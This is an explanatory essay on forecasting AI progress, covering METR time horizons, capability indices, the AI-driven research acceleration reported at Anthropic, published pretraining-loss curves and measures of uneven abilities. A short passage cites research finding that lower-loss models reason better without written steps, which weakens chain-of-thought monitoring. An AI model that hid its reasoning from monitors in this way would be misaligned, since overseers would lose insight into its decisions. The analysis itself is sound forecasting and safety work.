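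Heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and greater test-time compute all arrived within a few months in 2024, so the trend lines don't show how much each contributed. WeirdML offers some evidence because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on its setup, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no break in the WeirdML trend, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed one.

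The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. The finding is good evidence that models began to improve faster at tasks like fixing bugs and proving theorems, but it provides very little evidence about whether they did so at reading charts.

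Forecasters can easily miss a break if they fit one line to the whole record. When METR (2026) combined results from its enlarged task suite with older estimates for early models, the time horizon still doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, exactly as in its original data. The only sign of a change was a slightly worse fit to a straight line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

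nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in ECI came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Each company's pace roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Because Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either break, they have now caught up.

### Two explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

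*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The main measure METR could publish was Anthropic's own version of ECI, which covers some unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as about 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

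Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration, but that METR believes AI systems doing research are probably the main reason it has continued. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

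nostalgebraist instead attributes the break to large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI, whose own break came before coding agents were good enough to cause it.

If reinforcement learning is responsible, the pace should settle at its new level, but if AI is speeding up research, it should keep rising as the models get better. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. At a constant pace, it would gain 7 points in three months and 29 in a year. If the pace rose steadily and doubled over the year, it would gain 8 points in three months and 44 in a year. A few months of results would therefore hardly distinguish the two explanations, but a forecast that short barely depends on which is right.

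The trend so far can be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its family of largest models, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits METR's chart well. The estimated pace depends on which models one includes. Without Mythos, it is about 35 points a year, which cannot last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Anthropic used Mythos to help train Opus, which let Opus catch up. All these trend lines rest on a few models, with large margins of error.

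Results from OpenAI count somewhat against METR's explanation. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools grew by about 900% between July and November 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a large effect at OpenAI too, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. However, a shortage of chips could also limit the number of experiments, and that number does not measure their quality. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, but gw attributes that mainly to delayed scaling-up.

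Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more training computation as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers' work and computation for experiments matter equally, so the rate of improvement in methods grows with the square root of the amount of work. Researchers would then need to get four to nine times as much done. She raises this to about ten times because improvements become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the real figure at about 12. The closeness of the two figures makes METR's explanation more plausible, but one comes from a very simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own productivity.

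Staff also disagreed about the cause. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

METR had access to figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation that it could use to test nostalgebraist's explanation directly, and it still concluded that AI assistance was the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Its conclusion deserves some weight. Outsiders cannot check it, but they can watch for a second break in OpenAI's trend. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI has already had its acceleration from reinforcement learning, so another lasting increase in its pace would need a different cause.

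The choice of benchmarks also affects the apparent pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not find a clear explanation for why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. If so, a company that concentrates on coding agents would appear to improve faster on Anthropic's index, and both indexes could be accurate for the tasks they include.

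### What a doubling time implies

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters extend them with the formula

later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a forecaster starts with five hours at the beginning of 2026 and projects 11 months ahead. The older doubling time of seven months gives about 15 hours, and the newer one of 3.6 months gives about 42. The table also shows the results of starting a little later, with METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

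| Starting point | November 2026 forecast, doubling every 7 months | November 2026 forecast, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours at the start of the year | 15 hours | 42 hours |
| 12 hours in February | 29 hours | 68 hours |

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster who had started from five hours would conclude that the horizon had doubled about every 4.5 months, while one who had started from 12 hours would conclude that it had grown slightly more slowly than even the old trend predicted. The difference comes from one model, Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR could estimate only very roughly. In a forecast for less than a year ahead, an error in the starting point can matter as much as an error in the doubling time.

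The 27-hour figure is also not a clean test of either forecast, because METR changed the tasks. It had to change them because models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Todd notes that many people expect horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially. The planning and error-correction skills a model needs for several weeks of work should also help it with several months of work. If horizons do grow faster than exponentially, no fixed doubling time will hold for long.

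### A backtest of six forecasting methods

Pimpale and colleagues tested how well trends of this kind predict scores on particular benchmarks. They compared six methods, each of which predicted a benchmark score from a model's training computation or release date. Some predicted the score directly. The rest first predicted a measure of overall ability, then used an S-curve to convert it into a benchmark score. That measure was either the main component from a principal-component analysis or an Elo rating, which Chatbot Arena calculates from users' votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

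The study used 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method on earlier models and testing it on later ones. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, for models that were the best so far.

| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through the main component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

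The most accurate forecasting method used only release dates and overall ability. Release dates work because they reflect both growth in computation and improvements in methods. They predict the ability of the best model available at a given date reasonably well, but that of models in general poorly, because companies also regularly release small, weak models. The test was short, with some periods lasting only two months, so it gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

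In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026, both with a simple harness and with the best public harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they expected 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they expected 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they expected a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of an expert.

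On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness made more difference than the progress the forecasters expected over the period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple harness and 62% with the best public one, a gap of 29 points. With the simple harness, they expected scores to rise only 21 points above Sonnet's. They expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best harnesses, but not until January 2028 with the simple one.

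By August 2025, about halfway to the target date, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, according to a comment on tdo's post. The S-curve behind the forecast implies roughly 76% to 80% for that month, so progress was close to the forecast or slightly behind it. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were based almost entirely on models from before reasoning training. Scores on this benchmark had not exceeded the forecast, but they were already near the top of the S-curve, where gains in ability raise them least.

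Forecasts of when a model would reach a given score were much less precise. The best guess for reaching expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Whether these scales measure ability

Lewis objects that neither ECI nor the time horizon has a true scale, on which equal steps would mean equal gains in ability, just as equal rises on a thermometer mean equal amounts of warming. ECI assumes a logistic curve, which treats a gain from 27% to 50% on any benchmark as equal to one from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores just as well and would give different distances between models. If so, a steeper line on the chart need not mean that ability is growing faster.

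Lewis accepts that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a similar chart, and ECI and rank have a correlation of about 0.97. He thinks it matters more that people design new benchmarks to suit current models. Many benchmarks from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These benchmarks also have slopes in the ECI formula that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The index could therefore have shown an acceleration in 2024 because its benchmarks had shifted towards what the new models did well. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentler slope, showed no acceleration.

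He sees a similar problem in the time horizon. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where the short tasks run out. If a long task consists of many short actions that must all succeed, as in the earlier 30-step example, steady progress on single actions would look like an acceleration once the long tasks start to affect the measurement. Fithian's finding that difficulty rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans also suggests that the shape of the trend depends partly on the tasks.

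Trends for individual companies weaken part of this argument. If new benchmarks had simply stretched the scale in 2024, Anthropic's models should also show a break that year, but they don't. Lewis could still be right that the new benchmarks favoured companies whose models had reasoning training. If so, models did begin to improve faster at reasoning tasks, but this would not show that they improved faster at other tasks. The join between short and long tasks also cannot explain a break in late 2025, because the leading models had passed it long before.

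Lewis also argues against treating the time horizon as proportional to ability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more than all earlier AI progress. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady progress by models produces exponential growth in the horizon. He finds that each additional 6% of tasks completed on METR's suite corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the gap between the forecasts of 15 and 42 hours is about 9% of tasks, or 20 tasks in a suite of 228.

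A forecaster can accept all this and still use time horizons. The prediction that a model will complete half of a set of 40-hour tasks is about those tasks, and anyone can test it without deciding what ability is. Lewis's argument rules out stronger claims, such as that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

For each task, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. But some tasks had only a few attempts, and METR had to estimate the time for tasks where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual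 difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because it depends on the ratios between them. If the people METR tested were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the ratio between any two would stay the same. The errors may not cancel when the horizons come from different sets of tasks. If the times for METR's new tasks alone were off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon behind its 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes both the 15-hour and 42-hour forecasts.

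METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, an error that would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Suppose the measured horizon grew from 1 hour to 16 hours in 20 months, which is four doublings of five months each. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the 1-hour tasks, the true horizon at the end would be 32 hours at the slower group's pace. That makes five doublings of four months each, so METR's trend would understate how fast the horizon grew.

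## Developers' own loss measurements: similar loss, different abilities

A developer can measure a model's pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, months before the model is released and outsiders can test it. The developer can also use the same text to measure loss for every model it trains. Until November 2026, the leading companies kept nearly all of these figures private, so outsiders could not check how well loss predicts what a finished model can do.

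### What OpenAI published

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, 机器之心 reports.

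A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average over the whole text), and a loss of 0.732 means about 48%. These differences look small, but over the same four years OpenAI's models went from writing short programs to solving famous open problems in mathematics.

Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on this scale began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He did not say which ones. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, the middle of that range, but this does not imply that any particular task becomes possible there.

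According to 机器之心, he preferred loss to benchmarks because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as easily, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. He also argued that a fall in loss can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. But it does not show which abilities these are, so a developer would only know to test the new model widely.

### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

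Kaplan replied for Anthropic by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures in the table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

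Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, about 70 times as much, and the score rose by 27 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which does not affect the loss.

Results on particular tests differ even more. Loss fell by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o1 and by 0.002 between o1 and o3, yet the first step brought a large gain on GPQA Diamond and the second a jump on FrontierMath. Somebody who knew only these losses in advance would have expected the three models to be nearly identical.

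Ranking models by loss can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 in the table, but it scored 12 points below o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither model was trained in long reasoning. The ranking by loss was correct for these two, as one would expect if loss works as a guide when post-training is roughly the same.

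Anthropic found the same thing in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. In other words, a model with a low loss is unlikely to end up weak, but reinforcement learning can make a model with a mediocre loss much more capable.

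OpenAI's curve shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from this that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

The curve may be somewhat too flat at the start. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900 and the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, for an average loss of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average of about 0.95. A real improvement could therefore look like no change. This would affect comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but not the one between GPT-4o and o3.

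### Why an average over text does not identify tasks

Even without reinforcement learning, two models could have the same loss and be good at different things, because loss is an average. In a file of 1,000 tokens, lowering the average loss by 0.01 lowers the total by 10. One model might do this by making every correct token about 1% more probable, which would hardly change what it can do. Another might leave 990 tokens as they were and make the correct token 2.7 times as probable at ten difficult places. If one of those places is in a line with a bug, the second model might fix the bug and the first might not.

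The choice of text matters too. OpenAI measured loss on code, so its figures are more relevant to fixing the bug than to writing the proof. Because the measurements include no images, a model could move far down Pachocki's scale without getting any better at reading the chart.

Raschka nevertheless finds it fascinating how well OpenAI's figures match people's impressions of how good its models are. The match is less close if one includes the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025.

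### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model, and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

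Loss fell in a step rather than steadily along the slower line. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly as much as the line shows for the whole period up to the break, and then hardly changed for almost three years. Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation for what happened next.

AI systems may be speeding up pretraining research. METR believes this is the main reason Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, and it could apply to OpenAI as well. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining, in quick succession, are conceivable as soon as 2027 and, according to Lorica, expects AI to contribute to them. But this is a forecast, so it does not show that AI caused the break in early 2026.

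gw thinks METR should have started from a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI released two years of delayed progress at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That is almost exactly when the line bends. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

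Some of OpenAI's own figures fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Part of the drop in loss in 2026 therefore only brought the company's main models back to the level it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, has suggested that the break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Recent models train more heavily on code, so a loss measured on code might fall faster than loss in general. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, but he adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

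The best evidence on Ord's concern comes from open models, because anyone can measure their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, and his main result changed little whichever he used. This makes code less likely to be a misleading choice. It might still be misleading for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more sharply than that of the open models.

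gw's explanation seems the strongest of the three for the timing, because it rests on events that people had described before OpenAI published the curve. It does not rule out a contribution from AI, since OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents during part of those two years. The choice matters for what happens next. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly again, perhaps at its average rate since GPT-4, which is about 0.041 a year. If AI is speeding up the research, the rate should stay at 0.156 or rise. The table starts from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026 and shows when OpenAI would reach the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities.

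| Fall in loss per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (rate since February 2026) | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.041 (average since GPT-4) | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.022 (rate before February 2026) | May 2028 | April 2029 |

The dates span more than two years, and even a forecaster who picks the right row knows only when new abilities should appear, not which ones. Reinforcement learning could also produce the same abilities earlier, at a higher loss.

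### Why the capability indices did not change pace

Neither ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index, shows a break in test scores in early 2026, although a break in loss would be expected to produce one if loss measures ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on 5 December. They suggested that a model's score depends both on the quality of its pretraining and on how efficiently it uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. More efficient token use can raise scores while loss hardly changes. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so they measure the two kinds of progress together.

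This could hide the break, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 2025 better pretraining added 2 points to OpenAI's scores and better use of tokens added 14, and that in 2026 pretraining added 12 and token use added 4. Loss would fall about six times as fast in 2026, but the score would rise by 16 points in both years.

This requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, which would be something of a coincidence. It is plausible if a company moves people and computation from one to the other, but Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offer it only as a hypothesis, in a kind of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A few months of scores may also not be enough to show a change of pace.

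Experiments on reasoning without written steps support the idea that loss tracks one of the two components. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and finds that pretraining loss and this ability correlate strongly, even after later training. Pachocki also notes that letting a model reason in writing does not lower its loss.

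A forecaster can therefore learn a little from loss about which abilities a model will have. When a developer reports a large fall in loss, the forecaster can expect gains in what the model does without writing out its reasoning. When scores rise at constant loss, as they did between GPT-4o and o3, the gains are more likely to be on problems where long reasoning helps, such as the proof. These categories are broad, though, and most useful tasks need both kinds of ability.

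The relationship between loss and reasoning can depend on a model's architecture. The OpenAI team found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without written steps, and draganover cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. In published experiments, looped models tend to have a higher loss than ordinary ones that reason equally well. If the report is right, OpenAI's latest models may reason better than their place on the curve suggests, and one with a loss of 0.76 may reason better than an older design with the same loss.

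### What loss predicted at Anthropic

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses for its models from Claude 1 onwards and for three unreleased models. Each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, has a loss of 0.237, and Anthropic's strongest unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. Between Mythos Preview and that unreleased model, loss fell by about 0.043 a year, twice as fast as before.

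METR has since added Anthropic's figures to its analysis. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before that, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining work and Anthropic did not.

Within 2026, loss was a good guide to the overall level of Anthropic's models. 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI for seven of them.

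| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.95, and only the unreleased model from August is out of order. But a straight line through these seven models gives a score of about 155 at a loss of 0.279, while the three Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. The line is right for 2026 models but 15 to 26 points too high for models from 2024 and early 2025, because Anthropic's post-training improved in between. A forecaster who fitted the line to the older models would predict scores that were too low for the newer ones.

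The close fit within 2026 may also be partly due to post-training, since Anthropic was improving pretraining and post-training at the same time. Ivanov tried to separate their effects. He fitted a formula that predicts the ECI of his 19 open reasoning models from the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI.

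In Ivanov's formula, ECI rises by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0) if loss stays the same. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%) came from something other than lower loss, such as better post-training or longer reasoning. On this estimate, someone who forecast overall ability from loss alone would miss about half the improvement, even if they knew future losses exactly.

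Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to closed models, and he fitted and judged the formula on the same 19 models, so it is not a backtest. All 19 had also already had reasoning training. When a company introduces such training, scores can rise much faster at constant loss. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, and Anthropic gained 10.5 in the eight months between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though these are AECI points and may not be exactly the same size as Ivanov's. A rate of progress estimated from a period without such a change would have been far too low for either company in the year it introduced reasoning training.

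Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it much more informative than the amount of training computation, because better algorithms have contributed so much to progress. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. A forecaster who can choose should therefore prefer a measured loss to an estimate of computation.

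By November Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.225, well below the 0.237 of its strongest public model. If companies kept publishing losses for unreleased models, outsiders would have some idea of how strong the next pretrained models are before they could test them.

Loss figures might become less reliable if they were used to set limits on development, which Pachocki and Kaplan both discuss. Kaplan lists ways a developer could raise its measured loss without making the finished model worse. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, switch to text diffusion, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be extremely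 capable. Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, so more of their progress would not be reflected in loss.

### Whether anyone predicted what would appear where

When OpenAI published its loss curve, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz quotes him beside the chart.

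Taken literally, the remark is hard to check and probably too strong. Outsiders could not have made such a prediction in these units, because OpenAI had kept the axis private until then, and OpenAI's staff might have made predictions that they never published. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company did predict both the model's loss on internal code and its success on many short programming problems. It based both predictions on computation, so together they amount to a forecast of what a model at that loss would be able to do.

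But much smaller models could already solve those problems sometimes, and OpenAI had set aside the hardest ones. Yudkowsky's point holds up much better for abilities that no earlier model had. Refuting it would require a dated forecast that a model with a loss of about 0.76 would start to make groundbreaking discoveries in mathematics. Pachocki made that connection only after the results were in. His statement about 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction, but it could come true in so many ways that nobody will be able to score it as a forecast of particular tasks.

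The remark also depends on the assumption that each capability appears at a particular loss. But o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, and only o3 could solve a fair share of FrontierMath. A forecast of where a capability will appear would also have to specify the post-training and the length of reasoning, which Pachocki's curve doesn't show.

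## Uneven abilities in tests and at work

Neither pretraining loss nor an overall score shows how much a model's abilities vary from task to task. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged model does well at some tasks and badly at others that people find about equally hard. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives a 2024 example in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Some of the best models that year, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice.

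### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. They work at Google DeepMind, and their method compares a model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

A model with a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average person, which puts it in roughly the top 2% if human scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues cap z at, for example, 3 in either direction, so that one task on which a model is vastly better than people does not swamp the rest. A model's z-scores on all the tasks make up its jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

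J = √(Σ(z − average z)² / N)

where N is the number of tasks. If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, J is 0. The table gives invented z-scores for three models with the same average.

| | Fixing bugs | Writing proofs | Reading charts | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Model B | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

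The index separates model C from the other two, but A and B have the same average and the same J. A software company should choose A, and a company that digitises old reports should choose B. Even with a perfect forecast of both numbers, neither company would know whether the next model will suit it.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests and two of Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. These scores gave a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both tests, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations respectively. J fell to 0.91 because the newer model had improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

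The tests may account for part of that fall. A model with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and J would be 0.47. The index therefore tends to fall as models approach full marks, even if their abilities remain just as uneven on harder tasks. Morris and colleagues also use different human baselines, comparing the model with experts on mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles. Gemini would look more jagged if it were compared with ordinary adults on both.

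The index also depends on which tasks it includes. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list. Psychologists' theories of human cognition supply ten to twenty broad abilities, few enough to read at a glance, but these may not match useful work. Lists of occupational skills are closer to real work but much longer, with about 14,000 skills in one European database. Records of what people use models for show which abilities matter now, but they lag behind changes in the models. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may make models more jagged and that different pretraining data may make them less so, but have not tested either idea.

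### Where models were still weak in late 2026

METR added tasks that require judgement to its November evaluation and found that models were still weak at them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

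Models had nevertheless improved at designing tests. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model can presumably clear this bar without being useful to METR, since otherwise the two findings would conflict. Such ratings are hard to extrapolate because nobody knows how far "borderline" is from "useful" or whether next year's raters will apply the same standard. Matt Putz, who worked on the evaluation, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

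### Weaknesses that closed quickly

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, its test of unfamiliar puzzle games, in March 2026, people could solve every game but the leading models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With OpenAI's adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9% in September. Models therefore took six months to overcome this weakness with the adapted harness, but had still not fully overcome it after eight months on the standard setup.

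The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap between Fable 5.2 and these other models from the same autumn is about half of the total rise over 13 months. That gap would have been hard to predict from a trend line through the earlier results.

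The starting scores didn't show which of the two gaps would close first, since both scores were near zero. There were decent arguments for the freelance projects, because businesses pay for them and they resemble the long practical tasks that developers were training on. There were also arguments for the games, because people find them easy, a program can keep score, and scores on ARC-AGI-3's predecessor had also started near zero and then risen. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 scored 3% on that test. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8%.

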